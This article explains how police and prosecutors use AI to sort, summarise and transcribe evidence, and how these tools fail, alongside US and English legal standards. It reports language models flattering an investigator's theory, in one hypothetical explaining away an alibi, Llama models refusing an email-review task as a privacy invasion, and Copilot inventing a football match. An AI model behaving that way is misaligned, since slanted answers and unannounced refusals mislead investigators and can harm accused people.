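# AI Tools for Reviewing Evidence in Criminal Investigations and How They Fail

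## How police and prosecutors use AI on evidence, and the legal tests it meets

Police and prosecutors use artificial intelligence to search, transcribe, summarise, sharpen and compare the material they collect in criminal investigations, such as phone contents, emails, body-camera video, jail calls and photographs of suspects. Some of the software uses machine learning of a kind that lawyers have used for well over a decade. Newer products use language models, AI systems trained to predict text, which enables them to summarise a document or answer questions about it. All of these tools make mistakes, and the law gives people a chance to catch them only at certain points between the first lead and the verdict.

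Police and prosecutors use AI mostly because of the volume of digital evidence. Around 20,000 devices may be waiting for forensic analysis in England and Wales at any time, according to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026). In 2022, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, counted more than 25,000 waiting devices for its *Inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics*, and that count left some out. The Home Office's news release *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* (July 2026) puts the average fraud case at over four million documents. At one minute per document, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, one person would need about 38 years to read them. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), a government-commissioned review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, puts the average Serious Fraud Office case at about five million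 documents and the largest case on the agency's system at 48 million.

Smaller cases have the problem too. Fisher cites an estimate of 7.4 digital devices in the average British home, any of which may hold thousands of items relevant to a case. A figure circulating in the United States is that about 70% of investigators lack the time to review all the digital evidence they collect. It comes from Guillaume Delepine, whose company, Longeye, sells software for reviewing such evidence. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* reported it in January 2026 as his claim.

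### What the tools do

The largest group of tools searches evidence for relevant material. Lawyers and police call this evidence triage, which means sorting a large body of material so that people look first, or only, at what seems to matter. At the start of 2026, Longeye was testing its system with 12 agencies, including one in Akron, Ohio, where detectives use it to search jail calls, interviews and police footage for passages such as confessions.

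Other software turns speech into text. NiCE Justice transcribes and translates recordings and extracts text from scanned pages; district attorneys in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, and Monterey County, California, have used it since December 2024, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), an entry in an Oxford atlas of AI in criminal justice. Defence lawyers have their own product, JusticeText, for reviewing body-camera footage.

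Some tools go further and generate text summarising the evidence. Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, writes a first draft of a police report from the audio of an encounter, and San Francisco police have piloted it for citations and lower-level cases. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has tried using generative AI to describe the documents in a case file. The characteristic failure of these tools is hallucination, output that reads as fact but has no basis in the source material. Fisher also worries that a model would write a bland description of a document where a person who knows the case may pick out a telling detail.

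Media forensics is the technical examination of images, audio and video to clarify, compare or authenticate them. Ordinary enhancement adjusts brightness or enlarges what the camera captured. AI enhancement can add detail that the software predicts from its training footage, and that detail may never have been in front of the camera. Authentication tools look for signs that someone has generated or altered a recording. The UK government's January 2026 policing white paper lists deepfake detection, facial recognition and control-room automation among the areas to which the government had already allocated over £50 million.

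Identification tools link a trace to a person. Facial recognition software converts a face into a set of numbers and ranks stored photographs by how closely their numbers match. The FBI's system covers more than 67 million arrest photos, and trained examiners from outside the case team must check its results. Fingerprint and number-plate matching have used similar comparisons for much longer. In *White paper sets out reforms to policing*, the Home Office promises English and Welsh forces AI tools to identify suspects from CCTV, doorbell and phone footage. In a report quoted by Computer Weekly, a House of Lords committee said it was "unconvinced" that police and courts are well enough equipped to make the best use of such technology.

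### Older ways of sorting

AI triage grew out of three older methods, all still in daily use. In a keyword search, software extracts and indexes the text of every document, and an officer looks up words in the index, using wildcards for variant spellings and operators such as AND, OR and NOT. The method is transparent and easy to repeat, but it misses slang, code words and anything the officer did not think to type. File-hash matching finds exact copies of known files. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and identical files always give the same string. Examiners compare the strings from a seized laptop with a list for known files, such as abuse images that police have already catalogued. Changing one pixel changes the string, so an ordinary hash will not find an edited copy. Image classifiers handle pictures that nobody has seen before. Developers train a neural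 network on labelled photographs until it can score a new one for the likelihood that it shows, say, a gun or a stack of banknotes, and the examiner looks at the pictures that score above a cut-off.

Software that ranks documents uses the same logic as a classifier. As Fisher describes it, an officer first reads a sample of files and labels each one relevant or not relevant. The software learns which features go with each label, scores the remaining files and lists them from most to least likely to be relevant. As the officer reads down the list, the software adds each new decision to its training data and updates the ranking. It can also flag a file for a second look if the officer marked it irrelevant but it scores high. Fisher notes that the process depends on accurate early decisions. If an officer starts by marking a suspect's denials irrelevant, the software will rank similar denials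 near the bottom.

### What a search finds and what it misses

Suppose investigators hold 10,000 items, of which 100 are relevant. A tool flags 200 items, and 80 of those turn out to be relevant.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not relevant | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 120 irrelevant items the tool flagged are false positives, or false alarms. The 20 relevant items it missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the tool flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 80 out of 200, or 40%.

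Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. A tool that flagged all 10,000 items would have 100% recall but only 1% precision, and would be no better than having no tool. A vendor who quotes a single "accuracy" figure may be hiding this trade-off. This tool is 98.6% accurate because it classifies 9,860 of the 10,000 items correctly, but a useless tool that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate on the same material.

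A reviewer who opens a wrongly flagged file, such as a birthday message, sees the mistake and loses about a minute. A missed item goes unnoticed because it stays among the 9,800 unflagged files, which nobody has a reason to open. Reading a random sample of those files is a weak check. If an officer read 500 of them, the sample would contain about one relevant file on average, and there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that the officer would find none and wrongly conclude that the search had missed nothing.

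Having a person review what the tool flags doesn't help much either. A careful reviewer can throw out all 120 false alarms and raise precision to 100%, but recall stays at 80% because the reviewer never sees the 20 relevant items the tool missed.

In February 2024 the Serious Fraud Office found that it had misconfigured Axcelerate, its search and ranking software, so that searches had been leaving out a number of documents because of their formatting. An officer looking only at the search results could not have known that documents were missing. The office reconfigured the software for new material and began re-analysing older material where necessary. Its director told Fisher that no significant new results had come up so far. Fisher took the episode as a reason to maintain and test the technology regularly rather than give it up, which seems fair.

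Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, makes all of this worse. An officer may act on a wrong match because the software ranked it first, or may stop looking because the software flagged nothing more. Even diligent officers can make these mistakes. After a tool has been right fifty times in a row, they have a decent reason to trust it, and they are also most likely to stop checking its results.

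### From lead to arrest and charge

Almost no legal test applies to the lead that starts an investigation. Detectives may look further into someone because of an anonymous call, a hunch or the top result of a face search, but the law governs what they do next.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest. Officers have probable cause when the facts they know from reasonably trustworthy information would lead a prudent person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. Courts consider all the circumstances together, and the standard is far lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Police in England and Wales need reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence and a reason why the arrest is necessary.

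The evidence gets a second review at the charging stage. For a US federal felony, a grand jury must ordinarily find probable cause before the case can proceed, and it hears only the prosecution's side. In England and Wales, Crown prosecutors decide most serious charges, normally by asking whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. They work from the file the police send them. If software wrote a summary in that file, or sorted the messages behind it, an error can affect the charge before any defence lawyer sees the material.

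### Disclosure

Disclosure, which American lawyers also call discovery, is the prosecution's duty to give the defence certain material, especially evidence that helps the accused. The constitutional minimum in the United States comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process when they withhold evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, whether or not they acted in good faith. Later decisions define evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome, and extend the duty to evidence known only to the police. It is harder to say how far the duty covers a seized hard drive that nobody has fully read, because the prosecution does not know everything on it.

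Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure is more specific. If the defendant asks, the government must let the defence inspect documents, data and objects in its possession that are material to preparing the defence, that it plans to use in its main case at trial, or that came from the defendant. The rule also covers the results of scientific tests and, since December 2022, requires a complete statement of the opinions the government's experts will give and their reasons. States have their own discovery rules, some of which are broader.

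Disclosure law in England and Wales focuses on unused material, meaning relevant material that the prosecution holds but does not rely on at trial. Investigators must record and keep anything that may have some bearing on the offence, the people under investigation or the surrounding circumstances, and a disclosure officer lists the unused material on schedules for the prosecutor. Under section 3 of the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecutor must then disclose any of it that, on a reasonable view, might weaken the case against the accused or help the defence. This test is objective, though Fisher met officers who were unsure of that. The duty to disclose continues until the verdict.

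On its face, the section 3 test is easier to meet than the *Brady* test. An English prosecutor has to consider whether an item could help the defence, while American courts applying the materiality standard after a conviction consider whether it would probably have mattered. Both tests depend on a person or software finding the item first. In July 2026 the British government agreed to amend the code of practice under the 1996 Act so that officers can use technology for that search without reading every file.

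### Trial

Very little machine output reaches trial. Most convictions in both countries follow guilty pleas, and many AI results serve only as leads to other evidence. Delepine advises Longeye's customers to leave the chatbot out of court: "Use the chatbot to find the actual moment in the evidence that matters". This is sound advice because the jury then hears the recording itself, but it also means that no judge ever has to rule on how the software found that moment or what it passed over.

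A party that offers an item of evidence in federal court must first authenticate it by showing that the item is what the party says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard, requiring only enough evidence to support a finding that the party's claim is true. For the output of a process or system, a party can meet this standard with evidence that describes the process and shows that it produces an accurate result.

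Expert and scientific evidence must pass a further test, which varies by court. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., excluded evidence from an early form of lie detector. Under *Frye*, a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field, so the judge looks mainly to what the relevant specialists think of it. New York and Washington State are among the states that still apply this rule.

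In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts, and it made trial judges responsible for deciding whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The judge may consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. No single factor is decisive. For a search tool, the error rate means recall and precision.

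Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, now contains the *Daubert* standard, and many states have adopted the same approach. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods. Under an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023, the party offering the expert must now show the court that it is "more likely than not" that each condition holds, and the expert's opinion must itself reflect a reliable application of the methods to the facts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* prints the old and new wording side by side.

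Federal Rule of Evidence 702 was amended in 2023 because some lower courts had been leaving juries to weigh weak methods that the judge should have ruled on first, according to the rules committee's reporter in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). The rule still applies to "a witness", however, so a software result offered without an expert can fall outside it. A proposed Rule 707 is meant to close that gap.

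English common law requires expert opinion to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis before a jury may hear it. This test is not codified, but the court's practice directions list points for the judge to consider, which overlap considerably with the *Daubert* factors.

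## Case-file assistants built on language models

A case-file assistant takes in investigation records such as phone downloads, jail calls, bank records and police reports, and answers typed questions about them in ordinary sentences. Detectives and prosecutors use it to find leads and prepare cases. Because its answers are rarely presented in court, they usually have to catch its mistakes themselves.

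### The products and their makers' claims

Thirty-five American agencies were in the early stages of adopting Longeye, the system that Akron detectives use on jail calls, in 2026, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*. Police create a separate file for each case, and the system draws only on what they upload. It accepts documents, data, audio and video, and it can produce written answers, timelines, maps and spreadsheets. Each analysis links to the original source. The system also keeps an audit trail, a record that lets someone else check how it produced a result.

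TimePilot, from the Maryland start-up Tranquility AI, accepts body-camera footage, doorbell video, phone extractions, payment-app records, prison calls and social media data. It also takes tower dumps, which list every device that connected to a cell tower during a given period. Tranquility claims TimePilot understands at least 120 languages and most slang. The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* reported that at least a dozen agencies had the product. Most were rural, and some had it free through grants. Max Dorsey, the sheriff of Chester County, South Carolina, got a special price by agreeing to use it on a single conspiracy case.

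Truleo and Allometric sell similar software. Truleo's "virtual crime analyst" costs $200 a month per user, and the company says hundreds of police departments have signed up. Seven jurisdictions, including a public defender's office, were piloting Allometric's AirJustice, and the company said the product had already helped secure at least one conviction. Larger evidence platforms have also been adding such features. Route Fifty's *Prosecutors turn to AI for evidence management and analysis* listed "automated case building" among the functions that district attorneys were buying, along with storage and transcription.

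The companies mostly advertise time saved. Tranquility's website credits TimePilot with the work of ten investigators on $60,000 a year, 14,520 hours saved and $418,846 in savings. The dollar figure is the hours multiplied by the hourly rate of a $60,000 salary over a 2,080-hour year. It leaves out the price of the software and the time people spend checking its output. Longeye's founder, Guillaume Delepine, says the system did about 34 years of detective work in a few months of 2026 by processing 25 million files. At 2,080 hours a year, that is about ten seconds a file. Detectives would never have opened most of those files, so it's hard to call all of this time saved.

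Lauren Cunningham, an Oklahoma City detective, says software has cut the time she spends monitoring murder suspects' jail calls from about 20 hours a week to less than five. Her account doesn't show whether she still catches everything she did when she listened for 20 hours.

None of these figures is an error rate, and there has been little independent testing. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who has evaluated Truleo, is optimistic about such products but told The Record that "we need a lot more evidence". The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) notes that British forces' own evaluations mostly suggest gains in productivity, and that the field needs more robust evidence of impact. The college planned to compare the tools' capabilities and costs and to work out how a later study could measure outcomes.

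### How an assistant builds an answer

The companies publish little about how their products work. Allometric told The Record that it uses language models from leading technology companies and does not train its own. These assistants generally rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the file for passages relevant to the question and a language model then writes an answer from them. The search is needed because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a single phone may hold a terabyte of data.

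The software starts by turning everything into text. It reads messages from phone apps' databases and uses character recognition on scanned pages. If it can't read an app's database, that app's messages never enter the system. A misread digit in a scan can turn one person's phone number into another's. Dates can also be wrong, because many apps store times in Universal Time, which puts a message sent at 9 p.m. in Oklahoma City on the following day. Recordings go through speech recognition, which can mishear or drop words.

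Next, the software splits the text into passages, often a few hundred words long. A split in the wrong place can separate "Were you there on Friday?" from "No, I was at my sister's", so the passage with the denial no longer shows what was being denied.

The software then indexes the passages by meaning. A model called an embedding model converts each passage into a list of several hundred or more numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a detective types a question, the software converts that as well and compares it with every passage, usually by this formula:

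similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list and p is the passage's. The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, with each list treated as an arrow in space. A score near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. This lets a search for "gun" find a message about a "strap", which a keyword search would miss. But a code word that only two people use will probably score low, as will a short reply such as "done".

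The software passes the highest-scoring passages, perhaps 20 of them, to the language model. If the passage that matters ranks 21st, the model never receives it. Some systems add a keyword search or have the model run several searches in turn. Both make it less likely that a relevant passage is missed, but the user still can't tell whether one was.

The language model then writes the answer, and it can hallucinate. It may merge two men called Chris, supply a motive that nobody stated or treat a joke as a plan. Longeye's maker stresses that its system is walled off from outside information, which keeps web pages out of the answer. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text before the police upload anything, and it can still fill a gap in the file with whatever usually comes next in similar stories.

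Finally, the assistant attaches links to its sources, but a link may open a genuine passage that does not support the sentence beside it. For example, the answer might state that a suspect threatened the victim and cite a message in which the suspect complains that somebody else did. Anyone who reads the linked message will spot the mistake, but a busy reader may see the link and move on without opening it.

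### A search that misses an alibi

In an invented case, someone broke into a warehouse on Canal Street at 11.40 p.m. on 14 March. Detectives suspect a man called Reed. They have uploaded the contents of his phone, the contents of his friend Cole's phone and the witness statements to a case-file assistant, 60,000 passages in all. One detective types, "What shows that Reed was at the Canal Street warehouse on the night of 14 March?" The assistant retrieves the five top-ranked passages.

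| Rank | Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reed to Cole, 12 March: "that warehouse on canal st is dead at night" | 0.71 |
| 2 | 14 March, 6.05 p.m.: Cole asks "canal st tonight?" and Reed replies "yeah if im free" | 0.68 |
| 3 | Neighbour's statement: a man in a grey hoodie outside the warehouse at 11.40 p.m. | 0.64 |
| 4 | Reed's map search, 13 March: "canal street parking" | 0.59 |
| 5 | Patrol officer's report of the break-in | 0.57 |
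| 3,112 | Reed to his sister, 14 March, 11.31 p.m.: "still at hospital w mum, waiting on scan" | 0.14 |

The model generates three statements, each linked to a passage: Reed knew the warehouse was empty at night, he agreed to go there with Cole if he was free, and a neighbour saw a man in a grey hoodie outside at the time of the break-in. The detective opens every link and finds that each passage is real and supports its statement.

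The file contains the hospital message, which could clear Reed. The message scores low because it doesn't mention a warehouse, Canal Street or a break-in. This is normal for an alibi, since an innocent person's messages from that evening are about something else. An investigator can't find the message by checking the citations, because the assistant cites only passages it retrieved.

The question "Where was Reed between 11 p.m. and midnight on 14 March?" would have been more likely to find the message, but might still have missed it. An ordinary filter listing everything on Reed's phone from that hour would certainly have found it, provided the software had read the times correctly. That list might run to 30 items and take a few minutes to read.

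Adams told The Record that hallucinations are unlikely in these products and that he worries more about the "quiet structural problem of omission". He may underestimate the risk of hallucination, but he is right that omissions are harder to catch.

### Answers that fit the investigator's theory

Suppose the search had returned the hospital message. The detective asked what shows that Reed was at the warehouse, and a model could answer accurately and still leave the message out. Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which means giving the answer the user seems to want. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. A model might therefore mention the message but suggest that Reed sent it to cover his tracks.

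Jumana Musa, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, says the problem can begin with the search. Investigators who believe a case involves a gun, a red sweatshirt and a blue car will ask the software for those things and may miss evidence that does not fit their theory.

One of Tranquility's demonstration videos shows how an assistant can build on an assumption in the user's question. The video uses evidence from the Boston Marathon bombing, and a user asks which leads about a suspect's travel to Russia "need to be followed up on". TimePilot lists steps that investigators should have taken and reasons why the trip was "particularly significant". The question assumed that the trip mattered, and a user who wanted reasons to doubt that would have had to ask for them separately.

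Context also makes the models more useful, so withholding the investigators' theory has a drawback. The language models in *Scout*, a prototype for sorting digital evidence, often gave better results when the prompt described the investigation (Murtuza, 2025). Asking each question in two versions, one for the theory and one against it, seems an easy precaution.

### Two studies on forensic data

Academic researchers have begun testing language models on the kind of data that police seize, though neither of the two studies described here tested a commercial product. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) used a copy of the data on a Samsung phone from public competitions that the phone-forensics company Cellebrite held in 2021 and 2022. The phone belongs to a character in an invented car-theft case, and its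 13 gigabytes of data include 61 apps and 2,864 databases.

The researchers converted the databases into rows of text and gave each row an identifier that linked it to its exact place on the phone. They then told OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick out items such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and web searches, and to score its confidence in each from 1 to 10. GPT-4 extracted 42 items from 2,000 rows, and 40 were correct, a precision of about 95%.

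They also reported a recall of 100%, but only by assuming that the model had missed nothing. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much evidence the model overlooked, which is what an investigator would most like to know. The test was also limited in scale, since 2,000 rows is a small fraction of the data on one phone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably extract data more accurately.

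In the next stage of the experiment, the researchers combined the items into 72 links, such as a connection between an email address and an app, and 68 were correct. In one failure, the system linked a cryptocurrency promoter's email address to Twitter although no log on the phone supported it. Every item still carried its correct identifier, so an investigator who traced an identifier would have found a real row of data. The researchers found the false links by checking against Cellebrite's published solutions, which investigators would not have in a real case.

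Their instructions also told GPT-4 to correct inconsistencies in the data, which is risky for a tool that handles evidence. In the paper's worked example, the email name "heisenbergercarro" in the raw data appears as "heisenbergcarro" in the cleaned version, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. This may be the researchers' typo, because a table elsewhere in the paper keeps the original spelling. In a real case, dropping those two letters could lead investigators to somebody else's account.

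Murtuza's Scout covers more kinds of material but measures less. It used Llama 3.3 for captured network traffic, Hermes 3 for emails and documents, Whisper for transcribing audio, and other models for images and video. The email test used the Enron collection, about 600,000 messages from the collapsed energy company. Murtuza first tried Llama models on it, but they often refused, treating the task as an invasion of privacy, so he switched to a more compliant model. An assistant that refused to process part of a case file without reporting it would create another kind of omission.

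Scout did flag some planted oddities, such as a document with a creation date in the future. Murtuza published sample outputs but withheld accuracy figures, saying that the models' answers vary from run to run. That variation is a reason to run the test many times and report the spread. He acknowledges that Scout misses things and warns that investigators must still examine every file it does not flag, which would mean that Scout changes the order of their work without reducing the amount.

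### The football match that never took place

Obvious fabrications can also go unnoticed, as happened at West Midlands Police in 2025. The force was not preparing trial evidence but advising Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should be allowed to attend a November match at Aston Villa. Somebody at the force searched for information with Microsoft Copilot, which is a general-purpose AI assistant rather than a case-file assistant.

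The force's written report for the group's meeting on 24 October stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote to the home secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee at the force had traced the statement to Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

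Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had no part in preparing it. The force therefore did not properly validate what it relied on, yet the report apparently had approval from the most senior level. Cooke also concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment of the Maccabi fans. Several of the report's other errors also made the fans look worse. For example, it said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, but Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

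The group had already decided on 16 October to ban away fans, so the invented match did not cause the ban. But other AI-derived material had reached the group's chair by then. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police commander's letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about the disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Not every error came from software. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later admitted that the report's figure of 5,000 Dutch officers was a "professional assumption".

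It took six weeks to establish where the West Ham sentence came from. On 1 December Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that it was the result of "social media scraping", and on 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing on 12 January. The committee accepted that he had not known about the use of Copilot, and cited evidence that it was unauthorised and that staff had not told him about it at first. An assistant that linked each statement to a document in a closed file would have made the West Ham error much easier to spot, which is a point in favour of Longeye's design.

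Guildford retired in January. By September, the police watchdog was investigating him and three others for gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In its final report, the inspectorate recommended that the College of Policing update its intelligence guidance to cover AI, and that chief constables put robust quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments.

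Two allegations about police use of AI in Derbyshire remain unproved. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that one officer is under criminal investigation over the alleged use of AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. A week earlier, Alex Murray, who leads the national PoliceAI centre, had said that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI, though he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of its misuse. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that a watchdog was investigating a senior detective in the same force over the alleged use of Copilot.

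### The argument over case-file assistants

Supporters of these tools have a strong argument that even a mediocre search will miss far less of a file than a person who has no time to read it. Oklahoma's prison service monitors nearly 50 million minutes of calls a year, enough to keep about 400 people listening full time. Its chief of operations, Jason Sparks, told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Indiana Lawyer, that Longeye's analysis of a contraband phone exposed a planned assault on a prisoner, which officers then prevented. In Oklahoma City, an investigator used Longeye to translate ten of a suspect's calls and found a confession in a child rape case.

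Vendors also say people remain in charge. Allometric's chief executive says attorneys remain responsible for finding and disclosing exculpatory evidence, and Truleo's co-founder says investigators decide how to use the summaries. Dorsey goes back to the source evidence before relying on anything from TimePilot.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a former public defender, doubts that overworked lawyers will do the checking. He calls summarising hours of footage "really just editorializing". Adams argues that the tools never save as much as promised because nobody can safely skip the due diligence. Musa fears that more exculpatory evidence will go undisclosed and that such failures will be harder to detect. She also objects that outsiders can't examine how the models work, whereas an independent expert can repeat a fingerprint comparison.

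Much of this disagreement depends on how people use the answer. If a detective wants a lead from calls that nobody would otherwise hear, a missed passage leaves the case roughly where it was. A missed passage is far more serious if a prosecutor treats the answer as a full account of the evidence and bases a plea offer on it. Tranquility's marketing encourages the riskier use. On its website, the company claims that TimePilot cuts plea negotiations from 30 days to three, and urges prosecutors to "Bring the receipts and get the pleas". The case involving the Oklahoma City confession is also likely to end in a plea agreement, and if it does, no jury will hear a challenge to the translation. Most cases that involve Longeye are still undecided, and courts have not settled when prosecutors must disclose that they used such a tool.

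Defence lawyers can use the same software. Longeye offers public defenders a discount, and Marc Caudel, a defence investigator who has been testing it, compares it to employing an intern. The defence has a strong reason to ask where Reed was at 11.31 p.m., which the detective in the invented case didn't ask, but it can search only the material that the prosecution hands over.

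## Automatic transcripts of recordings

A case-file assistant searches text, so a speech recogniser must first transcribe every recording. American police run this software on jail calls, interviews and body-camera footage, and several forces in England and Wales have been exploring it for body-worn video and 999 calls. The linguist Lauren Harrington writes in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry that opened in 2025, that some evidence-storage systems produce a transcript at the click of a button. Officers search the transcript, a language model may summarise it, and other software may draft a police report from it, so a wrong word can end up in the summary and the report before anybody plays the recording.

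### How a recogniser chooses words

Whisper, a free model that OpenAI released for download in 2022, is the best-documented example. It processes a recording in 30-second windows, padding any shorter piece to that length. It converts each window into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. The neural network's encoder turns the spectrogram into lists of numbers that represent the sound, and its decoder writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder scores every token in its vocabulary based on the sound and the text it has already written, and the software usually picks the one with the highest score.

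The decoder is a language model that also receives sound, as Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. It has learned which words usually go together, which helps with most speech because it can tell "their" from "there", but can cause errors when the recording is noisy. Harrington describes a test on a phone recording from a noisy pub, in which one system transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage".

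Older recognisers made the trade-off explicit by multiplying two probabilities:

score = P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term is the probability of that sound if somebody spoke those words, and the second is the probability of the words in ordinary language. Suppose a speaker says "dragon curry" and, with invented numbers, that "drug coverage" is ten times as common a phrase. In a quiet room the sound might fit "dragon curry" 100 times better, which makes it ten times as probable as "drug coverage". In a loud pub the sound might fit it only twice as well, which makes "drug coverage" five times as probable. Whisper's network handles both terms together, so they can't be read off separately, but its output also depends more on which words are common as the sound gets weaker.

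When a recording is silent, there is almost no sound to overrule the language side of the model. To leave a window blank, the decoder has to choose a special end token before it writes any words. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the end token's score helps separate silence from speech, but that some word often scores higher. The decoder then continues from that word in fluent sentences, as it was trained to. Whisper also calculates a separate no-speech score, which helps only if the program running the model checks it. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models at scale, doesn't offer that check.

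### The word error rate

Developers usually report accuracy as a word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. If somebody speaks 200 words and the software gets six wrong, drops three and adds one, the word error rate is 10/200, or 5%.

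Word error rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose a witness says in a 2,000-word interview that a man "reached toward his waistband", and the transcript has "reached into". That single substitution gives an error rate of only 0.05%, but reaching into a waistband sounds much more like drawing a gun, and the difference could decide whether an officer was justified in shooting the man. Harrington gives the example of a system that drops "not" from "I did not do it".

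Invented text barely affects the word error rate. A fabricated ten-word confession would add only half a percentage point to the rate for a 2,000-word interview. The formula divides errors by the number of words spoken, so it can't score text that a recogniser produces when nobody speaks. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, recommend reporting a separate hallucination rate. They also point out that testers often remove words such as "um" before comparing a recogniser's transcript with the reference transcript, and that some recognisers delete them automatically. In a police interview, a jury may need to know that someone hesitated before answering.

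### Invented passages

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known with *Careless Whisper*, a study now mainly of historical interest. They used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the speech into 13,140 clips averaging ten seconds and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, and checked those clips by hand.

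The researchers confirmed that Whisper had invented passages in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, since their method missed any invention that was the same in both transcriptions of a clip. They judged 38% of these transcripts harmful because the invented text described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. In one clip, a speaker retold a story about a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and a number of killings.

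The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for those without. Errors were more likely in clips with longer pauses, which fits the explanation that the decoder fills gaps. Police interview many very elderly people and people speaking a second language, and the researchers suspect that both groups face the same risk.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, Whisper still invented text in only 12 of the 187 clips. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the clips through five other companies' services, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. This was a weak test because they had chosen the clips because Whisper had failed on them.

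Later work has found the problem in other companies' systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested recognisers on files containing only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for about 25% of the files and FunASR for 29%. The paper's own model, trained to register uncertainty, wrote text for 4.5%. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3, still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, wrote words for 62% of 42 silent clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds.

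Current systems do far better when somebody is speaking. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) compared recent recognisers on five kinds of speech and found that Qwen3-ASR invented text in between 0.014% and 0.345% of samples. These results are compatible with the earlier ones on audio without speech, which matter more to police than to a company transcribing meetings because a body camera records long stretches of traffic, radio chatter and walking, and a hidden microphone in a car may record hours in which nobody talks.

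Developers can suppress invented text, but they risk deleting real speech as well. Borodin and colleagues tested a small version of Whisper that wrote text for 96% of non-speech clips. Retraining the scoring of its end token cut that to 0.2%, but the model then returned nothing for 68% of clips containing speech. Using Whisper's own no-speech score as a filter worked much better, leaving text on 4.3% of the non-speech clips and rejecting no more than 10% of the speech. Even that loss is serious for evidence, since the rejected speech might include a mumbled denial. Zolkepli avoided some of the trade-off by training Whisper on clips without speech together with clips in which a synthetic voice says the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and also recognised more of those phrases when the audio contained them.

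### Covert recordings and police interviews

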